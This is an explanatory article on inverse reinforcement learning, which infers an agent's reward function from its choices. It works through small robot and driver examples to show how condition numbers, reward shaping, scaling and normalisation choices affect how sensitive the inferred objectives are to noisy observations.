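# Inferring AI objectives from behaviour: how well the condition number predicts sensitivity to noise

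## The inverse problem: from observed choices back to objectives

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring an agent's objective from its behaviour, whether the agent is a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program. An analyst records what the agent does, assumes some rule by which objectives lead to choices, and looks for an objective that fits the record. Control engineers call the task inverse optimal control, and economists have long estimated people's preferences from their decisions in much the same way. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives examples in which a labour economist watches workers choose between job offers, a health researcher tries to infer how physicians weigh risk against benefit when they choose treatments, and an engineer records expert pilots flying a helicopter. In each case, the data contain situations and choices but not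 the objective.

Inferring an AI's objectives from its choices is an inverse problem. A forward problem goes from cause to effect, such as predicting a CT scanner's X-ray readings from the tissue inside a patient. The inverse problem is to reconstruct a picture of the tissue from the readings. Inverse problems are often very sensitive to error. A slight mistake in the readings can ruin the picture, and a slight mistake in a record of behaviour can greatly change the inferred objective. The condition number is the standard measure of how much small errors in the data can change the result.

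### From objective to behaviour

The usual description of an agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process. It has a set of *states*, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of *actions*. Each action leads to a next state, possibly by chance. A *reward function* $R$ attaches a number to each action in each state, and this is the objective the analyst is after. A *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, fixes how much less a reward counts for every step it lies in the future, so that the agent's total is

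$$R(s_0,a_0)+\gamma R(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2)+\dots$$

A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Together, the policy and the environment determine how often the agent will take any given action, so the policy completely describes the agent's behaviour.

A robot starts in a hallway. It can sweep the hallway for a reward of 1 and stop, or walk to the workshop for no reward, repair a chair there for a reward of 2, and stop. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$, the repair is worth $0.9\times 2=1.8$ from the hallway, so it is better than sweeping. With $\gamma=0.4$, it is worth only 0.8, so sweeping is better. The same rewards can therefore lead to different best behaviour, and an analyst inferring rewards from behaviour alone has to know or assume the discount factor.

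Rewards and a discount factor alone do not determine what the robot will do, because agents do not always take the best action. The analyst therefore also needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how choices follow from the objective. Skalse and Abate (2024) treat three such models as standard in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

Under *exact optimality*, the agent always takes an action with the highest value. An action's value, $Q^*(s,a)$, is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting optimally from then on.

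*Boltzmann rationality* allows mistakes, and makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta Q^*(s,a')\big)}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how reliable the agent is. Near zero it gives almost random choice, and a large $\beta$ gives almost perfect choice.

*Maximum causal entropy* builds the randomness into what the agent maximises. At each step the agent collects its reward plus a bonus, $\alpha$ times the entropy of its policy in that state, where entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. The policy that maximises this sum is the *soft-optimal policy*. It has the same exponential form, with $\beta$ replaced by $1/\alpha$ and $Q^*$ replaced by a soft value:

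$$Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha\log\sum_{a'}\exp\big(Q_{\text{soft}}(s',a')/\alpha\big)\Big]$$

where $s'$ is the next state. A Boltzmann-rational agent may slip now but values the future as though it would never slip again. A soft-optimal agent takes its own later randomness into account. Skalse and Abate offer a train journey as intuition: a person with limited powers of planning may prefer a slower direct train to a faster route that one missed connection would spoil.

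For the robot, with $\gamma=0.9$ and with $\beta$ and $\alpha$ both equal to 1, the three models give these probabilities:

| Behavioural model | Walks to the workshop | Repairs, once there |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality | 1 | 1 |
| Boltzmann rationality | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Maximum causal entropy | 0.75 | 0.73 |

The soft-optimal robot walks more often because the workshop has two decent jobs, and the entropy bonus adds value to having a choice between them.

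Once the analyst has fixed the environment, the discount factor and a behavioural model, each reward function determines a policy (exact optimality also needs a rule for breaking ties). This function from objectives to behaviour is the *forward map*. Under the two noisy models, a small change in a reward changes the action probabilities only slightly, though the Boltzmann version has kinks where two later actions tie. Under exact optimality, the forward map is a step function. Raising the reward for sweeping from 1 to 1.79 leaves the policy unchanged, but raising it to 1.81 makes the robot switch from never sweeping to always sweeping.

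### Hadamard's requirements

Inferring an objective means inverting the forward map, which may not be possible. In 1902 the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard set out the conditions for a problem to be well-posed. Schönlieb and Shumaylov (2025) list them in *Data-driven approaches to inverse problems*: a solution exists, it is unique, and it depends continuously on the data. Inferring objectives from behaviour can violate all three conditions.

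Existence fails when no objective could have produced the observed behaviour. Skalse and Abate give the example of a behavioural model that allows only deterministic policies, applied to data from an agent that randomises. Noisy models give every action some positive probability, so an action that never appears in the data can be fitted exactly only by giving it an infinitely low value. Existence also fails when the analyst describes the objective with a few parameters but takes many measurements, because noise then pushes the data outside the set of behaviours that the forward map can produce. In these cases, analysts usually accept the nearest fit.

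The failure of uniqueness is harder to avoid. The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all actions equally good and therefore any expert's behaviour optimal. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) notes that this is true of every problem of this type. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem "inherently ill-posed" because several rewards can share one optimal policy.

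Noisy models rule out the zero reward in most cases, since an agent with nothing to gain would follow one particular, very random policy, but they do not make the answer unique. For example, adding 1 to both workshop rewards and subtracting 0.9 from the reward for the walk leaves the robot's policy unchanged under all three models. Researchers call this kind of change potential shaping. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the rewards compatible with a soft-optimal policy form a family with one freely chosen number for each state, so more data of the same kind cannot identify a single reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit the computer scientist Stuart Russell with observing in 1998 that the ambiguity remains even with perfect information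 about optimal behaviour.

Stability is the requirement that concerns noise. Suppose the analyst knows every reward except the one for sweeping, and assumes the robot is exactly optimal. If the robot always walks to the workshop, the analyst can infer that sweeping is worth at most 1.8. But if a logging error records a sweep in one of a thousand shifts, the analyst has to conclude that sweeping is worth exactly 1.8, because an optimal robot mixes two actions only when they are equally good. Changing 0.1% of the data has reduced the range of possible values to its upper end point.

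The soft-optimal model behaves better, because the inferred difference in value between two actions is $\alpha$ times the logarithm of their odds, and logarithms are continuous. But they are also very steep near zero. If $\alpha=1$ and an action's true probability is 0.5, recording it as 0.501 changes the inferred difference by 0.004. If the true probability is 0.001, an error of the same size, recording it as 0.002, changes the inferred difference by 0.69. Belomestny and colleagues accordingly estimate the policy first and then reconstruct the reward from it, and they bound how much of the error in the policy carries over to the reward.

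Sharpening a blurred photograph is hard for a related reason, as Schönlieb and Shumaylov explain. Blurring almost wipes out fine detail, so undoing it means dividing by very small numbers, which also amplifies any noise in the photograph. The condition number can distinguish a shift of 0.004 from one of 0.69, but continuity cannot, because it is a yes-or-no condition.

### Singular values and the condition number

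It is easiest to start where the forward map is just a matrix. Analysts often write a reward as a weighted sum of features, and look only for the weights. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a self-driving car that has to merge into heavy traffic and learns from recorded trajectories how drivers weigh speed against safety. Suppose, as a simplification, that two measurements $y$ of a driver's behaviour depend on a weight for speed and a weight for safety, together $x$, through

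$$y=Ax,\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}0.505&0.495\\0.495&0.505\end{pmatrix}$$

The two rows are nearly the same, so both measurements respond to the sum of the weights and hardly at all to the difference between them. Changing the weights by a distance of 1 moves the measurements by 1 if both weights rise equally, but by only 0.01 if one rises as much as the other falls. These stretching factors, 1 and 0.01, are the *singular values* of the matrix. A two-by-two matrix turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse, and the singular values are the half-lengths of the ellipse's axes.

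Inverting the matrix replaces each stretching factor with its reciprocal. If the true weights are (1, 1), exact measurements would also be (1, 1). An error of size 0.01 in the weak direction changes the measurements to (1.007, 0.993) and the inferred weights to (1.71, 0.29). The weights have moved by 1, a hundred times the size of the error. A driver who cares equally about speed and safety now looks like one who cares almost six times as much about speed. An error of the same size in the strong direction gives weights of (1.007, 1.007), a negligible change.

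The *condition number* is the largest singular value divided by the smallest nonzero one, here $1/0.01=100$. (A singular value of exactly zero corresponds to a change in the objective that doesn't affect behaviour. No inverse exists in that direction, so the analyst has to set it aside first.) For an invertible linear system, the condition number is the largest possible ratio of the percentage error in the answer to the percentage error in the data. The driver example reaches this maximum, with a 0.7 per cent error in the record producing a 71 per cent error in the weights.

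A related quantity, the *amplification factor*, is one divided by the smallest nonzero singular value. It converts an absolute error in the data into an absolute error in the answer. For the driver it is also 100, but only because the largest singular value is 1. Multiplying every entry of $A$ by ten lowers the amplification factor to 10 but leaves the condition number at 100.

Real forward maps are curved, so no single matrix describes them everywhere. Near any one objective where the map is smooth, though, the *derivative matrix* does the job. Each entry is the rate at which one observed probability changes as one reward changes. Take the Boltzmann-rational robot again, and let the rewards for sweeping and for repairing be unknown and the rest known. The derivative matrix is

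$$J=\begin{pmatrix}-0.214&0.193\\0&0.197\end{pmatrix}$$

The rows stand for the probabilities of walking and repairing, and the columns for the rewards for sweeping and repairing. The top left entry means that an extra 0.1 of reward for sweeping lowers the probability of walking by about 0.021. The singular values are 0.32 and 0.13, which gives a condition number of about 2.5 and an amplification factor of 7.7. An error of 0.01 in the recorded probabilities would therefore move the inferred rewards by at most about 0.08. The robot is an easy case compared with the driver. For a curved map, these figures come from the *local inverse*, the linear approximation from behaviour back to objectives, and hold only for errors small enough that the curvature does not matter.

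### Where the problem came from

Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, asked which criteria would lead to a given optimal policy, and found methods for some simple cases. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, started from a given control law and set out to "find all performance indices for which this control law is optimal", giving a complete analysis for linear systems with a quadratic cost and a single control variable. Kalman was looking for all the objectives that fit, so the lack of a unique answer was part of the problem from early on. A lecture at McGill University (2024) traces the work in control theory up to 1994, when Boyd and colleagues characterised the general linear-quadratic case.

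Economists approached the problem through dynamic discrete choice models, in which a person adds a random shock, hidden from the economist, to the value of each option and picks the option with the highest total. Rust in 1987, and Hotz and Miller in 1993, developed methods for estimating rewards in these models. Kang proves that if the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) with mean zero and unit scale, the economists' model and maximum causal entropy with $\alpha=1$ produce the same policy from the same reward. The randomness in choices comes from hidden shocks in the economists' model and from a bonus for randomness in maximum causal entropy, but the two can't be distinguished from any record of states and actions. Under these assumptions, any finding about sensitivity to noise in one field therefore applies to the other.

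In artificial intelligence the problem dates from Russell's 1998 paper. Arora and Doshi report that two of Russell's motives were to build computational models of human and animal behaviour and to learn something that would still apply when the environment changed, as a reward function often does where a copied policy would fail. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Russell characterised the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal, and called its large size "degeneracy". To choose from this set, they used a heuristic that prefers a reward under which the observed policy beats its rivals by as much as possible. Ziebart and colleagues introduced the entropy approach in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), working on navigation and driving, where the data are noisy and the drivers imperfect.

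### Uses in AI, and the meaning of drift

AI developers can use inverse reinforcement learning to learn what people want, so that a system can serve it. Owain Evans and a co-author name Russell as the most notable proponent of this approach to learning human values. Developers already routinely train language models with a related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. They fit a reward function to people's judgements of a model's answers, then train the model to score well on it. An analyst can also apply inverse reinforcement learning to an AI system, observing its choices to try to infer its objectives.

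Both uses require a more accurate objective than imitation does. Skalse and Abate point out that someone who only wants to copy a demonstrator can use a wrong reward as long as it helps the copying, but someone who wants to understand an agent's motives cannot. The inferred objective must predict what the agent would do, or what a person would want, in situations that haven't been recorded, and two rewards that agree on the recorded situations may disagree on new ones.

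When an analyst repeats the inference on fresh data, the inferred objective will move, often only because the observations contain errors. Movement with this cause is called *drift*. The error itself is called *observation noise*, which is the gap between the recorded behaviour and the behaviour the agent's policy would show with unlimited, exact data. An error of 0.01 is not unusual. If a robot walks to the workshop 69 per cent of the time, an analyst must record about 2,100 shifts before the typical sampling error in that probability falls to 0.01. If measurements of the driver carry errors of this size, an analyst could infer weights of (1, 1) one week and (1.71, 0.29) the next, even though the driver had not changed.

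An analyst with ordinary data would probably also miss a real change from the first pair of weights to the second. The driver would have come to care six times as much about speed as about safety, but the measurements would shift by only 0.01. False alarms and missed changes are both likely where the singular value is small.

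## Find which objectives the behaviour cannot tell apart

An *unidentifiable direction* is a change to the objective that doesn't change the behaviour at all. It shows up as a singular value of zero, and the analyst has to find and remove all such directions before computing a condition number.

Skipping this step can produce a misleading number instead of an obvious failure. Suppose an agent chooses once between two jobs, with utilities of 2 and 1, by the exponential rule with $\alpha=1$. It picks the better job with probability 0.73, and the derivative matrix is

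$$J=\begin{pmatrix}0.197&-0.197\\-0.197&0.197\end{pmatrix}$$

The rows correspond to the probabilities of the two jobs and the columns to their utilities. The singular values are 0.393 and 0. The second is zero because the data determine the difference between the two utilities but not their sum. With the zero removed, one singular value remains and the condition number is 1, so the difference is easy to infer. Rounding error usually prevents a computer from producing an exact zero, so a program may return $10^{-17}$ instead and give a condition number above $10^{16}$, which could be mistaken for extreme sensitivity to noise.

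### A constant added to every utility

The zero comes from adding the same number $c$ to both utilities. This multiplies both exponentials by the same factor, which cancels when the rule turns them into probabilities. An exactly optimal agent would not change its choice either, since adding $c$ to both utilities does not change which job is better.

In decisions that unfold over time, adding a constant to every reward is sure to leave behaviour unchanged only if every path collects the constant equally often. In a task that never ends, an extra $c$ at each step adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to the value of every path, so the policy stays the same. In a task that ends, some paths can be longer than others and collect the constant more often. The earlier robot gets rewards of 1 for sweeping, 0 for walking and 2 for repairing, with $\gamma=0.9$. Adding 1 to every reward raises the value of sweeping to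 2 and the value of the longer path to $1+0.9\times3=3.7$. The longer path's lead grows from 0.8 to 1.7, and a Boltzmann-rational robot with $\beta=1$ walks 85 per cent of the time instead of 69. An analyst who removed the constant would therefore discard something that can be inferred from the robot's behaviour.

### Potential shaping

Potential shaping is a more general change. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, called its potential, and replace the reward with

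$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Entering a state adds its potential to the return, and the next step subtracts it with the same discount, so the two terms cancel. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and it is the same for all paths from that start.

Suppose the robot now works without a break, and at each step either stays in its room or moves to the other one. Let $\gamma=0.9$, and give the hallway a potential of 0 and the workshop a potential of 10.

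| | Stay in hallway | Move to workshop | Stay in workshop | Move to hallway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Shaping term | 0 | +9 | −1 | −10 |
| New reward | 1 | 9 | 1 | −10 |

A robot that starts in the hallway, moves to the workshop at once and stays there gains 9 from the shaping term for the move and loses 1 at every later step. The discounted losses add up to $0.9/(1-0.9)=9$, so the net change is zero. Every path that starts in the workshop loses a discounted total of 10, whether the robot stays for ever or leaves immediately.

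Under either reward, a soft-optimal robot with $\alpha=1$ leaves the hallway 59 per cent of the time and the workshop 3 per cent of the time, but the two rewards suggest different motives. Under the original, the robot prefers being in the workshop to being in the hallway. Under the new one, it values staying in either room equally, but strongly prefers to enter the workshop and strongly prefers not to leave it.

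If a task never ends, adding a constant to the reward is a special case of shaping, because giving every state the potential $k$ adds $-(1-\gamma)k$ at each step. If the task ends, the potentials cancel on paths of different lengths only when the end state has potential zero, so the states can't all have the same nonzero potential.

### Redistribution and scaling

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) considers two further changes. One, called *S′-redistribution*, arises when the reward depends on where the agent ends up. Suppose the workshop door sticks, and the robot gets through on 80 per cent of attempts. A reward of 1 for getting through and 0 for getting stuck averages 0.8 per attempt, as does a reward of 0 for getting through and 4 for getting stuck. The standard models use only the average, so a robot with the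 first reward acts exactly like a robot with the second. If someone oils the hinge and the success rate rises to 95 per cent, the averages become 0.95 and 0.2, and the two robots behave differently. Analysts who write the reward as $R(s,a)$, as Cao and colleagues do, have already taken the average, so this direction does not appear in their calculations.

The other change is *positive scaling*, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number. It doesn't affect the choices of an exactly optimal agent, but it does affect choices under the noisy models, because larger differences in reward make mistakes rarer. Doubling the utilities of the two jobs, for example, raises the odds of picking the better one from 2.7 to 7.4. The analyst can infer the scale from behaviour only if they know how reliable the agent is. Doubling the rewards and halving $\beta$ leaves every choice probability unchanged,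 so when $\beta$ is unknown, scale becomes an unidentifiable direction too.

| Change to the reward | Exact optimality | Boltzmann rationality | Maximum causal entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, in a task without end | invisible | invisible | invisible |
| Potential shaping | invisible | invisible | invisible |
| Redistribution over next states | invisible | invisible | invisible |
| Positive scaling | invisible | visible if $\beta$ is known | visible if $\alpha$ is known |
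| Anything that does not combine these | often invisible | visible | visible |

In the bottom row, the noisy models differ from exact optimality. Skalse and Abate draw on earlier proofs that shaping and redistribution are the only changes to a reward that leave Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy policies unchanged. They also use the result that two rewards rank all possible policies in the same order exactly when they differ by some combination of shaping, redistribution and positive scaling. Under a correct noisy model, therefore, every reward that fits the behaviour ranks policies in the same order as the true reward, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. The ambiguity starts to matter when the analyst uses the reward in a new environment or interprets its individual values as a description of motives.

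### What a soft-optimal policy determines

For soft-optimal agents there is an exact formula for everything that fits. Let $V(s)$ be the soft value of a state, meaning the total of discounted rewards and entropy bonuses that the agent can expect from there. The exponential rule says that $\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)$ equals $Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)-V(s)$. Writing $Q_{\text{soft}}$ as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and rearranging, gives

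$$R(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

An analyst can estimate the policy and the dynamics from a long enough record, but $V$ never appears in that record. Cao and colleagues prove that the policy does not restrict $V$, because substituting any function $v$ for it in the formula gives a reward that produces exactly the observed policy.

Let $R$ be the reward given by the formula with $v$ in place of $V$. Then $R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$ equals $\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)$. The soft value of the state is therefore $\alpha\log\sum_a\exp\big((\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s))/\alpha\big)$, which equals $v(s)$ because the probabilities add up to 1. So $v$ is the soft value function for this reward, and the exponential rule gives back $\pi$. Conversely, every reward that fits the policy has a soft value function, so the formula covers all of them. Two rewards that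 fit the same policy differ by $w(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[w(s')]$, where $w$ is the difference between their value functions. This is potential shaping with $\Phi=-w$.

Counting gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward consists of $nk$ numbers, but the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent ones because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so $n$ numbers remain free. The two-room robot has four rewards and two independent probabilities, which leaves two free numbers, one potential for each room.

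The theorem applies to a single environment where the analyst knows the dynamics, the discount factor and $\alpha$, and where every action has some chance of occurring. Observing the same agent under a second discount factor or different dynamics can leave only a constant in the reward unknown. Magnac and Thesmar proved a similar result in 2002 for discrete choice models in economics, though Cao and colleagues note that randomness enters choices differently in those models.

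Setting $v$ to zero everywhere gives the simplest reward that fits, $R=\alpha\log\pi$. For the two-room robot, it assigns −0.88 to staying in the hallway, −0.53 to moving to the workshop, −0.03 to staying there and −3.39 to leaving it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call such rewards myopic because every state has the same future value, zero, so looking ahead makes no difference. We can't tell from the policy alone whether the robot leaves the hallway for what it will gain later or for the reward of the move itself. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy methods tacitly assume the second.

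### Linear rewards

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, $R=\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$, and the agent is soft-optimal with a fixed number of steps, the unidentifiable directions are the same for all weights $\theta$. The analyst doesn't know $\theta$ in advance, but because of this result only needs to find the directions once, not again for each guess.

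Their argument uses a matrix $H(\theta)$, the second derivative of the best achievable total of reward and entropy bonus. The first derivative of that total is the vector of expected feature totals, for example how many steps the robot expects to spend in each room. If the analyst summarises behaviour by these totals, $H(\theta)$ is therefore the derivative matrix of the forward map, and its zero singular values mark the unidentifiable directions. For any change $\xi$ to the weights,

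$$\xi^\top H(\theta)\,\xi=\frac1\alpha\sum_t\mathbb{E}\big[A_t(\xi)^2\big]$$

The advantage $A_t(\xi)$ is how much more of the extra reward $\xi\cdot\phi$ the action at step $t$ earns, now and later, than the policy's average in that state. The sum is zero only if the extra reward never favours one action over another. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this happens exactly when the extra reward is a shaping term on all the paths the agent could take. A soft-optimal agent gives every action some probability, so the set of possible paths does not depend on $\theta$. The definition of shaping doesn't depend on $\theta$ either, so the unidentifiable directions are the same for every $\theta$. If no path from the starting states reaches some situation, the behaviour doesn't constrain the reward there either. The formula of Cao and colleagues leads to the same conclusion for discounted tasks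 that never end, because the difference between two rewards that fit the behaviour, $w(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[w(s')]$, does not contain the policy.

Only the singular values that are exactly zero stay the same as $\theta$ changes, and the others can shrink a great deal. If the utilities of the two jobs differed by 10 instead of 1, the nonzero singular value would fall from 0.39 to 0.00009. A program that treated everything below 0.001 as zero would then discard a direction that could be estimated with enough observations. It is safer to look for the zeros where all utilities are equal, because there the agent picks each job half the time and the nonzero singular value is 0.5. The directions found there can be used at every other $\theta$.

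Some families of features have no unidentifiable directions. Suppose the analyst assumes that moving between rooms earns the robot nothing, and that only the two rewards for staying are unknown. A shaping term that leaves both moves at zero would need the hallway's potential to be 0.9 times the workshop's, and the workshop's to be 0.9 times the hallway's. Both conditions hold only if the two potentials are zero, so the behaviour determines the two rewards. This depends on the assumption about moves. If moving does earn or cost the robot something, the inferred rewards for staying will be wrong however long the record is.

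### Regions and jumps under exact optimality

For an exactly optimal agent, the invisible changes do not form a tidy set of directions. Keep the assumption that moves earn nothing, and call the rewards for staying $h$ in the hallway and $w$ in the workshop. With $\gamma=0.9$, the robot has four possible policies:

| Rewards | Optimal policy |
|---|---|
| $w>0$ and $h<0.9w$ | Go to the workshop and stay there |
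| $h>0$ and $w<0.9h$ | Go to the hallway and stay there |
| $h>0.9w$ and $w>0.9h$, both positive | Stay wherever it is |
| Both negative | Keep moving |

The four conditions divide the plane of possible rewards into wedges, and the forward map is constant inside each wedge. Its derivative there is zero in every direction, including directions that change the objective a great deal. For example, $h=1,\ w=2$ and $h=-1,\ w=0.1$ lie in the same wedge, so the robot goes to the workshop and stays there under both. Yet the first pair makes the hallway half as rewarding as the workshop, while the second gives the hallway a penalty ten times the size of the workshop's reward. A soft-optimal robot's behaviour would distinguish the two pairs, because it would linger in the hallway more often under one than the other.

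The optimal policy can jump at the border between two wedges, where actions tie for best. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses these jumps with language models in mind, since their training often rewards many different answers equally. The optimal action values don't jump, because changing every reward by at most $\varepsilon$ changes them by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The policy is also continuous if the best action is unique in every state and remains so for all nearby rewards.

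Suppose two actions tie in some state and the agent takes one of them. Xu raises the value of the other by $\varepsilon$ and uses the Bellman optimality equation to find a reward that produces the altered values. This reward is within $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$ of the original, but the agent now switches entirely to the other action, however small $\varepsilon$ is. If the agent instead splits its choices evenly among $m$ tied actions, the slightest advantage for one still shifts a share $(m-1)/m$ of the probability onto it, which is half for two actions and nine tenths for ten.

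The derivative is therefore zero inside a wedge and does not exist on a border, so there is no condition number to compute at any reward. Xu proves that an entropy bonus makes the policy change gradually again, though it also makes behaviour more random. But a very small bonus is of limited use to the analyst. In a single choice between two options, the probability of picking one changes at the rate $p(1-p)/\alpha$ as its utility changes. With utilities one unit apart, the rate is 0.197 for $\alpha=1$ but only 0.00045 for $\alpha=0.1$. As the agent becomes more reliable, its behaviour away from the borders responds less to its objective.

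### Three ways to deal with the ambiguity

An analyst can fix a normalisation, work with whole classes of equivalent rewards, or report every reward that fits the behaviour. The choice affects how much drift the analyst sees.

Economists usually normalise by assuming that the reward of one *anchor action* is known in every state, an approach Kang associates with Magnac and Thesmar. The formula for $R(s,a)$ then gives one linear equation per state for the unknown values $V(s)$. These equations have a unique solution, which determines all the other rewards.

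For the two-room robot, the analyst could anchor the reward for either moving or staying. With exact data, setting the reward for both moves to zero recovers the original rewards of 1 and 2 for staying. Setting the reward for staying to zero in both rooms instead gives 8 for moving to the workshop and −11 for leaving it. Both answers reproduce the policy perfectly, but they predict different behaviour if the door is then locked, so that an attempt to leave the hallway goes nowhere. Under the original reward, staying earns 1 and trying the door earns 0, so the robot tries it 27 per cent of the time. An analyst who had set staying to zero would predict more than 99.9 per cent. To predict behaviour in a changed environment, the analyst therefore needs outside knowledge to support the anchor, such as a measured penalty for moving.

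Belomestny and colleagues choose a representative reward without outside knowledge. Among the rewards that fit the policy, they take the one with the smallest mean square, weighting each state-action pair by how often the expert visits it. They call this the *least-squares reward*. It is the component of $\alpha\log\pi$ orthogonal to all the shaping terms.

To compare the three representatives, suppose the true probability of staying in the hallway is 0.413 but is recorded as 0.423, and the workshop data are exact. For simplicity, the least-squares row weights every state and action equally. Rewards are listed in this order: stay in hallway, move to workshop, stay in workshop, move to hallway. Drift is the Euclidean length of the change in all four rewards.

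| Representative | Reward inferred from exact data | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Moving earns zero | 1, 0, 2, 0 | 0.034 |
| Staying earns zero | 0, 8, 0, −11 | 0.33 |
| Least squares | 0.25, −0.72, 1.25, −0.78 | 0.027 |

The same error in the record changes the inferred rewards ten times as much under one normalisation as under the other. If staying earns nothing, the value of a room is $-\alpha\log\pi(\text{stay})/(1-\gamma)$, and dividing by $1-\gamma$ multiplies any error in the logarithm by ten before it reaches the inferred rewards. This amplification comes from the choice of normalisation, not from how informative the behaviour is. A condition number for an inferred reward therefore means little unless the analyst also states the normalisation.

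The least-squares reward avoids this amplification because an orthogonal projection cannot make an error larger. Belomestny and colleagues bound its error by the error in the estimated policy, times $\alpha$ and a logarithmic factor that grows when the model allows very rare actions. The bound has no factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, but one returns if the analyst has to approximate the dynamics. The resulting error in the projection can be as large as $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the error in the dynamics, or 18 times for $\gamma=0.9$. Low drift also does not make the least-squares reward true. In the example, it penalises both moves, which the original reward neither penalises nor favours. Belomestny and colleagues describe it as one representative of the rewards that fit, and do not claim that it removes the ambiguity.

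Treating all rewards that differ only by shaping as one class removes the need to choose a representative. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that each class corresponds to exactly one soft-optimal policy and vice versa. The forward map on classes is therefore one-to-one, and its derivative has no zero singular values. A natural way to measure drift is the shortest distance between a reward in the old class and a reward in the new one. Because all classes are parallel, this equals the distance between their least-squares representatives, which is 0.027 in the example. The analyst still has to decide how to weight the states and actions, but no longer has to choose arbitrary potentials.

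The most cautious course is to report the whole *feasible set*, meaning every reward that fits the behaviour. Belomestny and colleagues review work that estimates such sets and bounds how much data this takes. For a soft-optimal agent the set is just the class, so reporting it only reminds readers what is unknown. For an exactly optimal agent the set is a wedge, or its equivalent in more dimensions. It includes rewards as different as $h=1,\ w=2$ and $h=-1,\ w=0.1$, which no single member can represent, so only the full set is an accurate answer, and its width matters more than any derivative.

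### A distance that ignores what behaviour cannot show

To measure how wide a set of rewards is, or how far an inferred reward has drifted, the analyst needs a distance between rewards. Skalse and Abate explain why Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences, can mislead in both directions. Multiplying a reward by a million moves it far without changing which policies are better. And if $R$ is any reward under which some policies are better than others, $0.001R$ and $-0.001R$ are close together, even though the best policy under one is the worst under the other.

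Shaping makes the Euclidean distance between rewards as misleading as scaling does. For the two-room robot, the original reward (1, 0, 2, 0) and its shaped version (1, 9, 1, −10) are 13.5 apart but produce identical behaviour. Swapping the rewards for staying gives (2, 0, 1, 0), which is only 1.4 from the original but makes the robot prefer the hallway.

Skalse and Abate use the *STARC distance* instead, which they and their colleagues had introduced in 2023. Computing it takes three steps:

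1. For each of the two rewards, find the smallest reward, in Euclidean length, that differs from it only by potential shaping and redistribution. Call the result $c(R)$.
2. Divide $c(R)$ by its length, so that it has length 1. If the length is zero, leave it alone.
3. Take half the Euclidean distance between the two results.

$$d(R_1,R_2)=\frac12\left\|\frac{c(R_1)}{\|c(R_1)\|}-\frac{c(R_2)}{\|c(R_2)\|}\right\|$$

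Step 1 removes shaping and redistribution, and step 2 removes scale. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and it reaches 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. Between these extremes, the distance depends on the angle between the two standardised rewards, and a right angle gives 0.71.

For the original two-room reward, step 1 gives (0.25, −0.72, 1.25, −0.78), the least-squares reward with equal weights. The shaped version gives the same four numbers, so the STARC distance between the two is zero. The swapped reward gives (1.25, −0.78, 0.25, −0.72). Both vectors have length 1.66, and dividing each by its length and halving the distance between the results gives a STARC distance of 0.43. STARC distance ranks the two pairs correctly, whereas Euclidean distance reversed them.

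*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Skalse and Abate, uses such a distance to measure ambiguity. The *diameter* of a set of rewards is the largest distance between any two of its members, or the limit those distances approach if there is no largest. Under the noisy models, the rewards that fit a policy have a STARC diameter of zero, but under exact optimality the diameter can be large. The rewards of the robot that likes the hallway and the robot that detests it are 0.74 apart, which corresponds to an angle slightly over 90 degrees, and no amount of data on the robots' optimal behaviour would tell them apart.

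The STARC distance has three drawbacks for measuring drift. It ignores scale, which a noisy agent with a known $\alpha$ reveals, so an analyst who wants to know how strong an agent's preferences are should stop after step 1. It can also exaggerate drift when an agent is nearly indifferent, because $c(R)$ is then very short and dividing by its length magnifies any error in it. Finally, it holds only for the dynamics and discount factor used in step 1. For example, the rewards (1, 0, 2, 0) and (0, 8, 0, −11) are at distance zero while the workshop door is open, but they imply opposite behaviour once someone locks it.

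## Compute the condition number of the local inverse

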